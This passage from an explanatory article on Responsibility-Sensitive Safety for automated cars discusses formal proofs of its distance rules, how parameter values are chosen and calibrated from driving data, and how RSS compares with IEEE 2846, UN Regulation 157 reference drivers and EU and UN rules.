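This works because RSS requires a car to do very little for the vehicle behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a slightly different rule under which a car must also speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. If the car ahead were braking at the same time, the duties to speed up and to brake would contradict each other. The monitor would have to consider all the vehicles together to resolve the conflict, which takes far more computation, and the proof would need a different method.

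A car in the middle of a queue has one duty to the car behind, which is not to brake harder than a_max,brake. It may also have to brake at a_min,brake or harder because of the car in front. It can meet both duties only if a_min,brake is no greater than a_max,brake, so the condition that rules out a crash midway through braking also keeps the duties consistent.

The proof extends to a queue of cars, because there are no collisions in the queue if no car ever hits the one in front of it. Crisafulli and colleagues agree with the original paper that this step is straightforward, and it took them only about 100 more lines of proof.

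### Sideways distance and the combined rule

RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, because with following distance alone, a car on a motorway would have to brake for every vehicle slightly ahead of it in the next lane. It measures each car's position along the lane, and its position across the lane as a fraction of the lane's width, so the same rules apply on bends. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane counts as driving straight ahead.

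In the sideways worst case, both cars accelerate towards each other at a_lat,accel for the response time, then brake sideways at a_lat,brake until neither is moving across the lane. They must end up at least a small distance μ apart, because no car can hold its sideways speed at exactly zero. If a car wobbles within a band of width μ and returns to where it was, RSS treats its sideways speed as zero.

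Let v_1 be the sideways speed of the car on the left and v_2 that of the car on the right, with movement to the right counting as positive. After the response time, these speeds are u_1 = v_1 + ρ a_lat,accel and u_2 = v_2 − ρ a_lat,accel. The safe sideways distance is

d_lat = μ + max(0, ρ(v_1 + u_1)/2 + u_1²/(2 a_lat,brake) − [ρ(v_2 + u_2)/2 − u_2²/(2 a_lat,brake)])

The terms before the square bracket give the distance the left car moves to the right, and the bracket does the same for the right car. Suppose the left car is drifting right at 0.5 m/s and the right car is not moving sideways. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 10 centimetres, the cars need to be about 63 centimetres apart.

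Under the combined rule, a situation is dangerous only when the following distance and the sideways distance are both unsafe, and the proper response depends on which became unsafe last. If one car is following another, the sideways distance is already unsafe, so the danger begins when the following distance also becomes unsafe, and the rear car must then brake. If two cars are side by side, the following distance is already unsafe, so the danger begins when one drifts too close to the other. Both must then stop moving closer sideways, which requires nothing of a car that is already driving straight.

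RSS holds the driver who cuts in recklessly responsible, because the danger begins when the sideways distance becomes unsafe, and that driver must then stop moving across. This basic rule alone would allow the other car to carry on at full speed, so RSS adds a duty to avoid avoidable accidents. If the driver cutting in does not respond properly, the other car must look for an evasive manoeuvre, assuming that the offender will keep accelerating or braking at the present rate. The manoeuvre must prevent the collision and end the danger within a set time. It must also be consistent with the car's proper response to all other road users, so that it does not cause a second accident.

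Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues omit the derivation of the sideways formula as straightforward, but Crisafulli and colleagues' proof for a row of cars side by side needs 64 case distinctions and is the most complex in their paper. The sideways case is harder because sideways speeds can have either sign and a car can go from drifting left to drifting right without pausing, whereas a car following another never has negative speed and can simply stop if it gets too close. Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways case to future work for that reason. Neither group proved the combined rule, for which the 2017 paper gives only a short argument modelled on the single-lane induction. Two independent machine checks leave little reason to doubt the following-distance theorem, but the combined rule has much weaker support.

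### Junctions and the switch to the fallback

The combined rule assumes that all lanes, in either direction, run alongside each other and bend together. Where roads merge or cross, checking neighbours one at a time can produce contradictory requirements. For example, a car may have to continue straight along one route because of one neighbour and stay in the centre of a diverging route because of another. RSS therefore uses separate definitions for such places, including right-of-way rules. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents what it calls the first formal framework for proving safety at junctions. Its algorithm calculates the conditions that a safety proof needs, so engineers do not have to guess them. In experiments, one such condition was safe, as proved, and not overly conservative.

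Even when the proper response is proven safe, the monitor still needs a rule for when to take over from a learned policy. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) includes the takeover in its proofs. It uses Event-B, a method that starts with a simple model and requires a proof that each more detailed version still obeys it. The car in the model has to pull over and stop at a chosen spot. In the final stage, the invariant is that the remaining distance to that spot is at least v²/(2b), where v is the car's speed and b is its comfortable braking rate.

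The attempt to prove this invariant showed when to switch. The monitor must hand control to the fallback if full acceleration over the next two control cycles could break the inequality. Checking only the current state would be too late, because the untrusted controller might accelerate before the switch took effect.

For the stages that involve other traffic, Kobayashi and colleagues assume that every other car keeps a constant speed, which is a much stronger assumption than the braking limit in RSS. Their car keeps an RSS distance from the vehicles ahead, calculated without a response time, but the proof does not cover what happens if one of them slows down.

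## Choosing the parameter values

The proof of the following-distance theorem establishes the form of the rule, but someone still has to choose the parameter values. The theorem holds for any values that keep a_min,brake below a_max,brake. The proof works whether a designer assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 5 m/s² or never harder than 50 m/s².

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a_max,brake is always a guess, because the quality of the front car's brakes can't be known from the car behind. A larger value covers more vehicles but makes the rear car drive more defensively. With no limit, they write, the formula means treating "every car in front of us as if it stands still". They want regulators to choose the values because each one in effect sets what drivers may assume about everyone else. They would also allow different values for dry, wet and icy roads.

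### The starting values in Intel's library

Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, published an open-source RSS library that needed parameter values to run. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* explains how its engineers chose the values and describes them all as suggestions.

| Parameter | Value | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Response time of the car itself | 1 s | A computer can react faster than a person, and a longer time would be too restrictive |
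| Response time of all other cars | 2 s | A common-sense figure for people; the car may not be able to tell who is driving the others, so it treats them all as human |
| a_accel | 3.5 m/s² | Ordinary cars reach 3.4 to 7 m/s² at low speed |
| a_min,brake | 4 m/s² | A rule of thumb from German driving schools |
| a_max,brake | 8 m/s² | The same rule of thumb |
| a_lat,accel and a_lat,brake | 0.2 and 0.8 m/s² | Cars in neighbouring lanes must be able to pass each other |
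| Sideways margin μ | 10 cm | Enough for small wobbles, with little effect on the distance |

The acceleration and braking limits are the same for every vehicle, because a car cannot reliably recognise the model in front and look up how hard it can brake. Only the response times fit Intel's description of these parameter values as a conservative starting point. The assumed acceleration is near the bottom of the range Intel quotes, and the assumed braking limit is well below the rate of up to 12 m/s² that Intel says modern cars can achieve.

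### What the values mean on the road

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with both cars at the same speed, the library's values give a safe distance of 13.9 + 1.75 + 37.8 − 12.1, or about 41 metres. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 25 metres here.

Much of the excess comes from assuming that the rear car might accelerate as hard as it can until it reacts. Intel illustrates this with a response time of 2 seconds. If the rear car stays at 50 km/h during that time, the required distance is about 40 metres. The distance rises to about 84 metres if the car accelerates at 4 m/s², reaching 79 km/h before it brakes.

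Intel suggests a rule that cars may accelerate only up to the speed limit. With the library's response time of 1 second, a car travelling at a 50 km/h limit would then need a following distance of 26 metres, almost exactly what driving schools teach. Intel also considered allowing a shorter distance when a car does not plan to accelerate, but rejected the idea for two reasons. The monitor would have to account for every unintended acceleration, such as rolling downhill, and if the RSS formulas became law, a car would have to keep the legal distance whether or not it planned to accelerate.

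On a motorway, the speed-limit rule helps much less. At 130 km/h, the library's values give a distance of about 152 metres, compared with 65 under the rule of thumb. Leaving out acceleration only reduces the 152 metres to 118. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the difference between the two assumed braking rates adds 12 metres at 50 km/h and more than 81 at 130.

By the same arithmetic, it is safer to assume that the car in front can brake harder, but this requires a longer following distance. Raising a_max,brake from 8 to 12 m/s², the most that Intel thinks modern cars can manage, adds 4 metres at 50 km/h and 27 at 130. Assuming that the car in front has unlimited braking brings the distances to 53 and 234 metres. That is only about 12 metres more in town than with the library's starting value, but on a motorway it would leave most of the lane empty.

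### The sideways puzzle

It is hard to find values for sideways motion that let two cars pass each other at all. Intel assumes a lane 3 metres wide and a car 2 metres wide, which leaves half a metre on each side of the car. In the worst case, the car accelerates sideways for the response time and then brakes, and its total drift has to fit within that half metre. Otherwise two cars driving straight in neighbouring lanes would count as too close whenever they drew level.

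If the limits on sideways acceleration and braking both equal *a*, the car moves ½*a*ρ² during the response time ρ and the same distance while it stops, for a total of *a*ρ². With a human response time of 2 seconds, the total is 4*a*, so *a* can be at most 0.125 m/s². Intel puts the limit below 0.1 m/s², which leaves room for the 10-centimetre margin.

A car that obeyed such a limit could hardly change lanes. Intel estimates that the manoeuvre would take almost 8 seconds, but that figure matches a sideways movement of only 1.5 metres. Crossing a full 3-metre lane would take about 11 seconds.

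Intel's solution is to let cars brake sideways harder than they accelerate sideways. A car accelerating sideways at 0.2 m/s² drifts 0.4 metres in 2 seconds and reaches a sideways speed of 0.4 m/s. Braking at 0.8 m/s² takes another 0.1 metres, which uses up the half metre exactly. With these values, crossing a 3-metre lane takes about 6 seconds.

The assumption that drivers stay within 0.2 m/s² is fragile, because that is about 2% of gravity and a driver who swerves around a pothole will easily exceed it. The limit has to be this low mainly because of the response time, since the distance depends on its square. If everyone reacted in 0.6 seconds, both limits could be about 1.4 m/s². But the 2-second response time is that of the human driver in the next lane, so a carmaker cannot shorten it.

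### Other sets of numbers

Researchers who use RSS for other purposes have picked quite different values. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the safe distance to find dangerous moments in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. It sets guaranteed braking to 6 m/s² so that the safe distance roughly matches the half-speedometer rule.

Regulators have also published parameter values. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, includes a driver model called the Fuzzy Safety Model. One of its distances has the same form as the one in RSS, but without the acceleration term and with 2 metres added for the gap at a standstill. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the parameter values as a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² for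 the car itself and maximum braking of 7 m/s² for the other vehicle.

The table compares the distances that these values give when both cars travel at the same speed.

| Source of the values | Response time | a_accel | a_min,brake | a_max,brake | At 50 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's library | 1 s | 3.5 | 4 | 8 | 41 m | 152 m |
| Hasuo's example | 0.3 s | 2 | 4 | 8 | 18 m | 98 m |
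| The highD study | 0.6 s | 5 | 6 | 8 | 21 m | 69 m |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.75 s | none | 4 | 7 | 23 m | 99 m |
| Half-speedometer rule | – | – | – | – | 25 m | 65 m |

All four formulas use defensible inputs, and at motorway speed the longest distance is more than twice the shortest. The highD values come closest to the rule of thumb, as intended, but you can't infer much about the parameters from the distance they produce. At 100 km/h the highD values give 48 metres, and so does a response time of 1 second with no acceleration and guaranteed braking of 5.6 m/s², which describes a car with a slower computer and weaker brakes.

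### Fitting the values to recorded driving

The same ambiguity makes it hard to calibrate RSS from traffic recordings. They contain plenty of data on gaps and speeds but very little on emergency braking, and fitting the parameters to the gaps alone cannot separate the effect of a fast reaction from that of good brakes.

Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021), in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, treat calibration as an optimisation problem. They check recordings of safe driving and of safety-critical moments against each other, so the method does not need a large collection of crashes. They evaluated the calibrated model on driving data from Los Angeles. Their team included engineers from Intel. A related project at Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility (IAM) set out to find representative values in existing American driving data. Mobileye is a member of the institute,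 and one of the project's two named experts works for Intel-Mobileye. Mobileye, which invented the rule, is therefore helping to choose its parameter values. It has the relevant expertise, but it also sells driving systems that would have to follow those values, so an independent group should repeat the exercise.

*Calibration and evaluation of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in automated vehicle performance* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines 200 events recorded in Shanghai in which another vehicle cut in. In each, the time to collision (the time until impact if both vehicles kept their present motion) fell below 3 seconds. Liu and Wang's team rebuilt the events in a simulator and replaced the human driver with an adaptive cruise control that used the calibrated RSS model. Average time to collision was 2.86 seconds longer than with the human drivers, and 0.94 seconds longer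 than with the same cruise control without RSS.

The second comparison is more informative, because the researchers chose events in which a human driver had nearly crashed. Almost any cautious controller would compare well with that driver. Neither comparison can show that the calibrated values are right, since a larger safe distance would probably have raised the time to collision further.

A later Shanghai study, *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), changed the acceleration term. The team extracted 6,146 episodes of one car following another on freeways, 223 of them near-crashes. They replaced the maximum acceleration in the formula with the car's own acceleration a moment earlier, if positive, and added a standstill gap. The simulated cars then followed more closely and drove faster on average, and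 in most of the near-crashes they still kept a much longer time to collision than the human drivers had. However, the change made the cars' acceleration somewhat unstable, and the team had to alter the controllers as well. The proof by Crisafulli and colleagues also doesn't support the change, because it covers acceleration during the response time, when a car that was coasting a moment earlier may speed up.

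*SafeCast* (2025) infers the limits on acceleration and braking from each road user's recent movements instead of fitting one set of values for everybody. This makes sense for its purpose, which is to forecast where road users will go. It would be a dangerous way to set a_max,brake for an envelope, because a car's gentle braking over the past few seconds gives only a lower bound on how hard it can brake.

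Setting a braking limit from even a large sample of data requires someone to decide how rare an event must be before the car may ignore it. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) makes that threshold explicit. If events that occur at least once in ten hours of driving count as foreseeable, the method gives an average deceleration of up to 2.34 m/s² for a vehicle braking ahead, far below the driving schools' 8 m/s². Using 2.34 m/s² as a_max,brake with the library's other values would violate the condition on the two braking rates, and the formula would return a safe distance of zero at 130 km/h.

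Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, question whether any fixed set of values can be right. They read the earlier calibration studies as showing that values matched to average human driving may be too lax for bad conditions and too strict for good ones. Their system uses a camera to detect grip and visibility, and adjusts the envelope to match. In 54 simulated runs in which the car ahead braked hard to a stop, the adjusted envelope succeeded every time. An envelope with values fixed for a dry road in clear daylight succeeded in 81.5% of runs, and in only half of those on snow. The fixed following distance was usually long enough, and most of the failures happened because the controller steered and braked as if the road were dry, so the car left its lane.

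### Does calibration turn tailgating into a standard?

People often follow too closely, so a committee that fitted an envelope's safe distance to human driving could give official approval to a leading cause of crashes. UDV's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), from the accident research arm of the German insurers, measured gaps from drone video and classed those under 2 seconds as critical. The half-speedometer rule gives a similar figure, 1.8 seconds at any speed. In the left lane of two-lane carriageways, more than 60% of gaps were under 2 seconds, and 28% were under 1 second. Following too closely was the driving error police recorded most often in injury accidents on German motorways, at about 30% of all errors in 2022.

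Human drivers don't keep a single following gap that the parameters could copy. Li and Yang (2025), in *Data-driven analysis of ACC car-following time gaps for different driving contexts*, found that drivers' preferred gaps shift predictably with the type of vehicle ahead, the lane and the lighting.

Whether recordings of human driving are good evidence depends on which parameter is being fitted. They are the right evidence for a_max,brake, even when they include bad driving, because it describes how hard other people's cars will brake. But the gaps drivers leave reflect how much risk they accept or fail to notice, which is no reason to build the same gaps into a machine.

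Another reply, from Althoff and Lösch in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, is that automated cars can keep roughly the same distances as human drivers without the same risk, because they react faster. Using recordings of more than 8,000 vehicles on a Los Angeles boulevard and a stretch of US Highway 101, they calculated how often vehicles were too close to the one in front. With a human reaction time of 2 seconds, the gap was unsafe 52% of the time on the boulevard and 61% on the highway. If automated cars had driven in exactly the same way but reacted in 0.3 seconds, the figures would have been about 3% and 1%.

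The result depends heavily on how hard each car is assumed to brake. Althoff and Lösch assume 8 m/s² for both, on the grounds that tyre grip on a given road varies little between makes. At equal speeds, the safe distance is then how far the rear car travels during its 0.3-second reaction time, or about 4 metres at 50 km/h. With the library's braking values and the same reaction time, it would be 16 metres, even with no acceleration. Many of the recorded gaps that were judged safe would presumably be too short under those values. Fast reactions therefore answer the tailgating objection only if the rear car can be relied on to brake about as hard as the one in front.

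### Who should set the numbers

Some of the values, such as response time and guaranteed braking, describe the car itself. A manufacturer can measure these on a test track, and a regulator can check the results. There is no obvious need for every company to use the same figures, and a company with better brakes could reasonably claim a shorter distance.

a_max,brake is different because it decides who is at fault. If the car in front brakes at 9 m/s² and the car behind hits it, a limit of 8 puts the responsibility on the front car, and a limit of 10 puts it on the rear car, if that car was following too closely. A company that chose its own limit would be writing the standard for its own blame. This is a good reason to accept the argument for regulation by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Mobileye has also asked for a wider debate, and Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* lists discussion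 among industry, regulators and the public as one of the aims of RSS.

The choice of limit affects ordinary drivers, because the car in front has a duty not to brake harder than the limit. Intel doubts that it would be possible, or tolerable, to forbid drivers to brake as hard as their cars can. If a child runs into the road, the driver should use all 12 m/s² that the brakes can deliver, yet under a limit of 8 m/s² that driver would be responsible for being hit from behind. Raising the limit to 12 m/s² would remove the conflict but would require those 27 extra metres on the motorway.

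*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends a lower limit by pointing out that people do not expect the car ahead to brake like a race car. It says the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", which suggests that countries might choose different values. Values can also differ within a single regulation. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes two more driver models associated with UN Regulation 157. One has a reaction time of 0.35 seconds, less than half that of the Fuzzy Safety Model, and brakes at 6 m/s². The other represents a careful and competent human and brakes at up to 7.59 m/s².

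## Deciding which behaviour of other road users to allow for

A pedestrian standing at the kerb could step in front of a passing car. If a monitor allowed for this, the car would have to crawl past every busy pavement, so designers assume that people at the kerb will stay there unless something suggests otherwise. Human drivers assume the same, and they slow down when they see a child chasing a ball. An envelope's reasonable worst case is the most dangerous behaviour by other road users that it is designed to handle, and its safety guarantee holds only if nobody behaves more dangerously than that.

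The braking limit for the car in front, a_max,brake, is one part of the reasonable worst case. Designers must also decide how fast people might cross the road, how far a cyclist might swerve and whether the driver behind will react in time. They must make these assumptions even about people their own car cannot see.

### People the car cannot see

RSS covers road users the car cannot see with its fourth rule, on limited visibility. If a parked van could be hiding a pedestrian, the monitor must allow for one stepping out at the worst moment, at any speed up to an assumed limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the first moment at which the car can see someone the exposure time. If the pedestrian moves faster than the assumed limit at or after the exposure time, the car is not responsible for the collision.

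The same approach applies to hidden vehicles. A car leaving a car park with a blocked view may assume that nobody on the street is driving above a set speed for that type of road. It edges out until it can see enough to join the traffic.

The limit on pedestrian speed has a large effect on how the car drives. Suppose a car passes a parked van with 2 metres between them, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². A pedestrian could emerge at any point during the car's approach. To rule out hitting that person, the car must be able to stop in the time the pedestrian takes to cover the 2 metres. If *b* is the car's braking rate, *s* the gap and *w* the pedestrian's speed, the car's speed *v* must satisfy

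v ≤ b(s/w − ρ)

If nobody emerges faster than 5 km/h, the car can pass at 20 km/h. One study listed in an IEEE overview (2022) found that jaywalkers averaged 1.8 m/s, which would reduce the car's speed to 13 km/h. A jogger at 4 m/s covers the gap in half a second, before the car has begun to brake, so no speed is low enough. A car that passes the van at 30 km/h is safe only if nobody emerges faster than 3.8 km/h, a slow walk. Many careful people drive like this, so ordinary driving already assumes that no child will run out.

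The fastest pedestrian in IEEE's list ran at 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of Usain Bolt. A designer who assumed pedestrians could run that fast would have to keep the car out of any street with parked vans.

### A standard list of assumptions

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard that IEEE published in April 2022, lists the assumptions that designers must consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. Behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of a set of common scenarios, the standard names the physical quantities on which a designer must set a limit.

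| Scenario | Limits that the designer must set for the other road user |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving next to someone | Sideways speed, sideways acceleration, response time |
| Driving with someone behind as well as in front | For the one behind: hardest acceleration, gentlest braking, response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road | Speed, how quickly they change direction, response time |
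| Someone approaching from the opposite direction | Hardest acceleration, gentlest braking, how far they wander within their lane |
| A junction with everyone in view | Hardest and gentlest braking, how quickly they change direction, response time |
| A junction with hidden road users | Hardest braking, how quickly they change direction, acceleration forwards and sideways |

Some of these limits concern danger, such as how hard the car in front might brake. Others assume a minimum of care. For example, a designer may assume that the driver behind will respond within a set time and brake at or above a set rate. The car's safety then depends partly on that driver noticing and braking, and a driver looking at a phone can violate the assumption without doing anything sudden.

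The standard expresses every limit as a symbol without setting its value. One company could assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 5 m/s² and another could assume 10, and both could comply. IEEE's overview describes the standard as the only one to provide a framework for acceptable risk, which seems generous because the document contains no numbers or pass marks. The standard is useful mainly because designers who follow it cannot leave out an assumption by accident, and assessors know which figures to ask for.

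The IEEE working group states in its scope that compliance does not show that a car is safe. The scope also excludes errors of perception and prediction, so a car could use sensible limits for pedestrians and still fail to detect one. The scenarios are building blocks, and IEEE does not present them as a complete list.

Two later documents build on the standard. One of them, IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025, is a recommended practice for choosing the values. It covers how to find values that suit the context and how to check them by looking at how the safety model behaves with them. It also covers how to update them as a scene develops. For instance, a designer might want the assumed crossing speed to rise if a child starts running towards the kerb. Like the standard, the recommended practice does not guarantee overall safety.

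IEEE has also approved an amendment, 2846a-2025. The original scope statement labelled the methods for checking compliance as informative, meaning optional guidance. The amended statement drops that label, which may mean the methods now carry more weight. It still excludes perception errors and keeps the warning about overall safety.

### Filling in the limits from recordings

In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried to supply the missing numbers. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, showing 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Their program treated each car in turn as the automated one, found moments that matched four of the standard's scenarios, and took the largest value of each quantity.

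Among 328 vehicles driving ahead of another, the hardest braking was 2.01 m/s², a quarter of the limit in Intel's library. Presumably nobody had to make an emergency stop while the drone was recording. Among 1,464 pedestrians crossing the road, the highest speed was 8.24 m/s, or about 30 km/h. The same method therefore produced a braking limit that was dangerously low and a pedestrian speed limit so high that it would stop a car from passing a parked van.

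These figures depend on how long the drone flew as well as on how people behave, because a longer recording can only raise a maximum. They also depend on definitions. For 73 cyclists riding beside a car, the highest recorded sideways speed was exactly zero, although they wandered by up to 66 centimetres, perhaps because sideways speed was measured relative to the direction the cyclist was facing. A designer who used that zero in a monitor would be assuming that cyclists never swerve.

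Certad and colleagues left out response times, which the recordings do not contain, and left hidden road users to future work. Their study is a useful demonstration of the method, but its numbers are not suitable for use in a car.

### The careful and competent driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have mostly instead described a human driver and asked whether that driver could have avoided the crash. UN Regulation 157 covers lane-keeping systems that drive on motorways but can ask a person to take over. It requires them to avoid any collision that a careful and competent driver could have avoided. The regulation turns this standard into calculations for three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, or the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle.

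For cut-ins, the main text has a simple rule. Let *v* be how much faster the automated car is than the vehicle cutting in. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s² until the speeds match, and the 0.35 seconds cover noticing the vehicle and building up the braking force. If the car is 50 km/h faster than the other vehicle, the threshold is 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 metres. The time is measured from the moment the other vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane, and the rule applies only if its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that.

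An annex to the regulation describes a simulated driver, called competent and careful, who reacts more slowly but brakes harder. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, set out how this driver responds to a cut-in:

1. The driver ignores the other vehicle while it stays within 0.375 metres of its normal position in the lane.
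2. When it has moved a further 0.72 metres sideways, the driver perceives a risk.
3. The driver takes 0.75 seconds to react, during which the car slows slightly.
4. The driver then brakes, reaching 0.774 g (7.59 m/s²) after 0.6 seconds, but only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

If the simulated driver crashes, the regulation treats the situation as unpreventable, and the automated car only has to reduce the severity.

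Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) objected that both of these models brake only in an emergency, whereas good drivers anticipate danger and slow down early. They proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model, which is now the regulation's second reference driver. It calculates one distance at which comfortable braking would be enough and a shorter one at which only hard braking would be enough. Between the two distances, it brakes gently at first and harder as the gap shrinks.

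### Four models on motorway traffic

The JRC team compared the regulation's two original models with RSS and their own model. They used highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways, and selected the 99 most severe cut-ins. Human drivers had avoided a crash in all 99, so a good model should class every one as preventable. The team also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles in neighbouring lanes where neither vehicle crossed the line, and counted how often each model braked anyway.

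| Model | Cut-ins wrongly classed as unpreventable | Pairs in which the model braked needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 cut-in rule | 14 of 99 | 0 |
| Competent and careful driver | 9 of 99 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 of 99 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 of 99 | 15,782 |

The errors in the first two rows are hard to defend. In the cut-ins that these models classed as unpreventable, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². A manufacturer could have cited the regulation to excuse crashes that ordinary drivers avoided by braking moderately.

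The other two models scored perfectly, but so would a model that braked at the slightest sign of danger, because none of the 99 cases was truly unpreventable. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked needlessly for about 6% of the pairs and RSS for 0.3%. Mattas and colleagues defend their model because its braking was mild and resembled that of the human drivers, who slowed down in 190,063 of the pairs for one reason or another. RSS braked rarely but hard, and in one case it slowed the car by 25 m/s (90 km/h). Mattas and colleagues expect other parameter values to change how hard RSS brakes, but not its tendency to brake either hard or not at all.

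The comparison is somewhat unfair to RSS, which is meant to surround another controller. The simulated RSS car had none, so it held a constant speed until a rule required it to brake. A learned policy inside the envelope could slow down early and so seldom trigger the monitor.

The JRC's simulations also produced crashes that only the RSS driver had. In these, a much slower vehicle just ahead drifts gradually into the car's lane. If the car kept its speed, it would get past before the other vehicle was in its way, but the RSS car brakes and they collide. These crashes look more like a fault in the simulated driver than in RSS itself, though they do show how easily an engineer can make a cautious rule dangerous when implementing it. The JRC version brakes whenever the sideways gap stays too small, whereas under the original rules the car looks for a manoeuvre that would prevent the collision.

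### Testing the reference drivers on near-crashes

The highD recordings contain no crashes and consist mostly of ordinary driving. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested the regulation's two reference drivers on harder cases, using 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, a slower vehicle cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time.

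The researchers reconstructed each event without the volunteer's braking, so the car kept a constant speed. They then substituted each reference driver's braking. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

The simulated competent and careful driver braked later than the volunteer in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds, and it crashed in three, all with the other vehicle moving sideways quickly. It waits for the vehicle to reach a certain position and then takes a fixed time to react, however urgent the situation. Olleja and colleagues gave it 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, whereas the JRC paper uses the 0.72 metres of sideways movement. A vehicle moving sideways at 1.8 m/s covers that distance in 0.4 seconds. For a slower vehicle, the JRC version would brake even later, so this difference does not explain the late braking.

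The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash. It braked before the volunteer in 28 of the 38 events, and its median lead across all 38 was 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the volunteer, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that this model is overly careful and that the other is not careful enough.

The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger. Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and the study found most of its near-crashes by looking for harsh braking, which drivers can often avoid by anticipating hazards. The researchers think the sample is probably average or somewhat worse than average. They cannot be certain, because they also excluded distracted drivers and the few actual crashes. The simulated careful driver did worse than this group, although a careful driver ought to do better.

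For the same reason, a careful driver might brake 0.7 seconds earlier than these volunteers did. The evidence of overcaution comes mainly from the extreme cases, such as the vehicle two lanes away. A reference driver that is too slow harms road users, because manufacturers are excused for crashes that people would have avoided, while one that is too quick harms manufacturers, who are held responsible for some crashes that no human could have prevented.

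In a later doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, Olleja (2026) argues that observed behaviour alone is a problematic basis for safety targets. Olleja suggests that reference drivers should also account for urgency and where people look.

### Limits in European Union law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* applies to fully automated vehicles such as robotaxis and shuttles, and sets numerical values for several assumptions about other road users. The 2022 version requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in towns and on rural roads to avoid any visible pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h and any visible cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current version dates from March 2026.

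The regulation's limit of 5 km/h (1.39 m/s) is slower than the average pedestrian speeds of 1.5 to 1.93 m/s found in the crossing studies in IEEE's list. The limit is a minimum for one test, and the regulation separately requires the vehicle to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical situations. Still, a manufacturer that treated the limit as the reasonable worst case would not be allowing for ordinary pedestrians.

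The regulation is much stricter about a vehicle ahead. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision even if the one in front brakes as hard as it can, provided nobody has just cut in. According to IEEE's overview, German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

The cut-in rule has the same form as the one in UN Regulation 157 but makes an exception for passengers who are standing or not wearing seat belts. A vehicle that is 60 km/h faster than the one cutting in must avoid a crash if the time to collision is above 1.64 seconds. With standing passengers, the threshold is 3.63 seconds, because it is based on braking of only 2.4 m/s² so that people do not fall over. The same cut-in can therefore count as avoidable or unavoidable, depending on whether braking harder could injure the vehicle's own passengers.

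### The new UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must match or exceed a competent human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules cover everything from systems that need a driver as backup to fully driverless ones. They require a safety case from the manufacturer and do not prescribe fixed tests.

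The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. Documents on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, now refer to them as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. UN News expected them to enter into force within about a month, but François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, said January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The later date is more plausible for the UN regulation because its agreement gives countries six months to object.

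Mattas and colleagues describe a range of ways to regulate automated cars. At one end, the regulator sets an overall safety target and the manufacturer must show that the car meets it. At the other, the regulator prescribes how the car must drive, as RSS would. UN Regulation 157 is in between, since it mainly specifies which crashes a car must avoid. The new rules move towards the first approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass marks.

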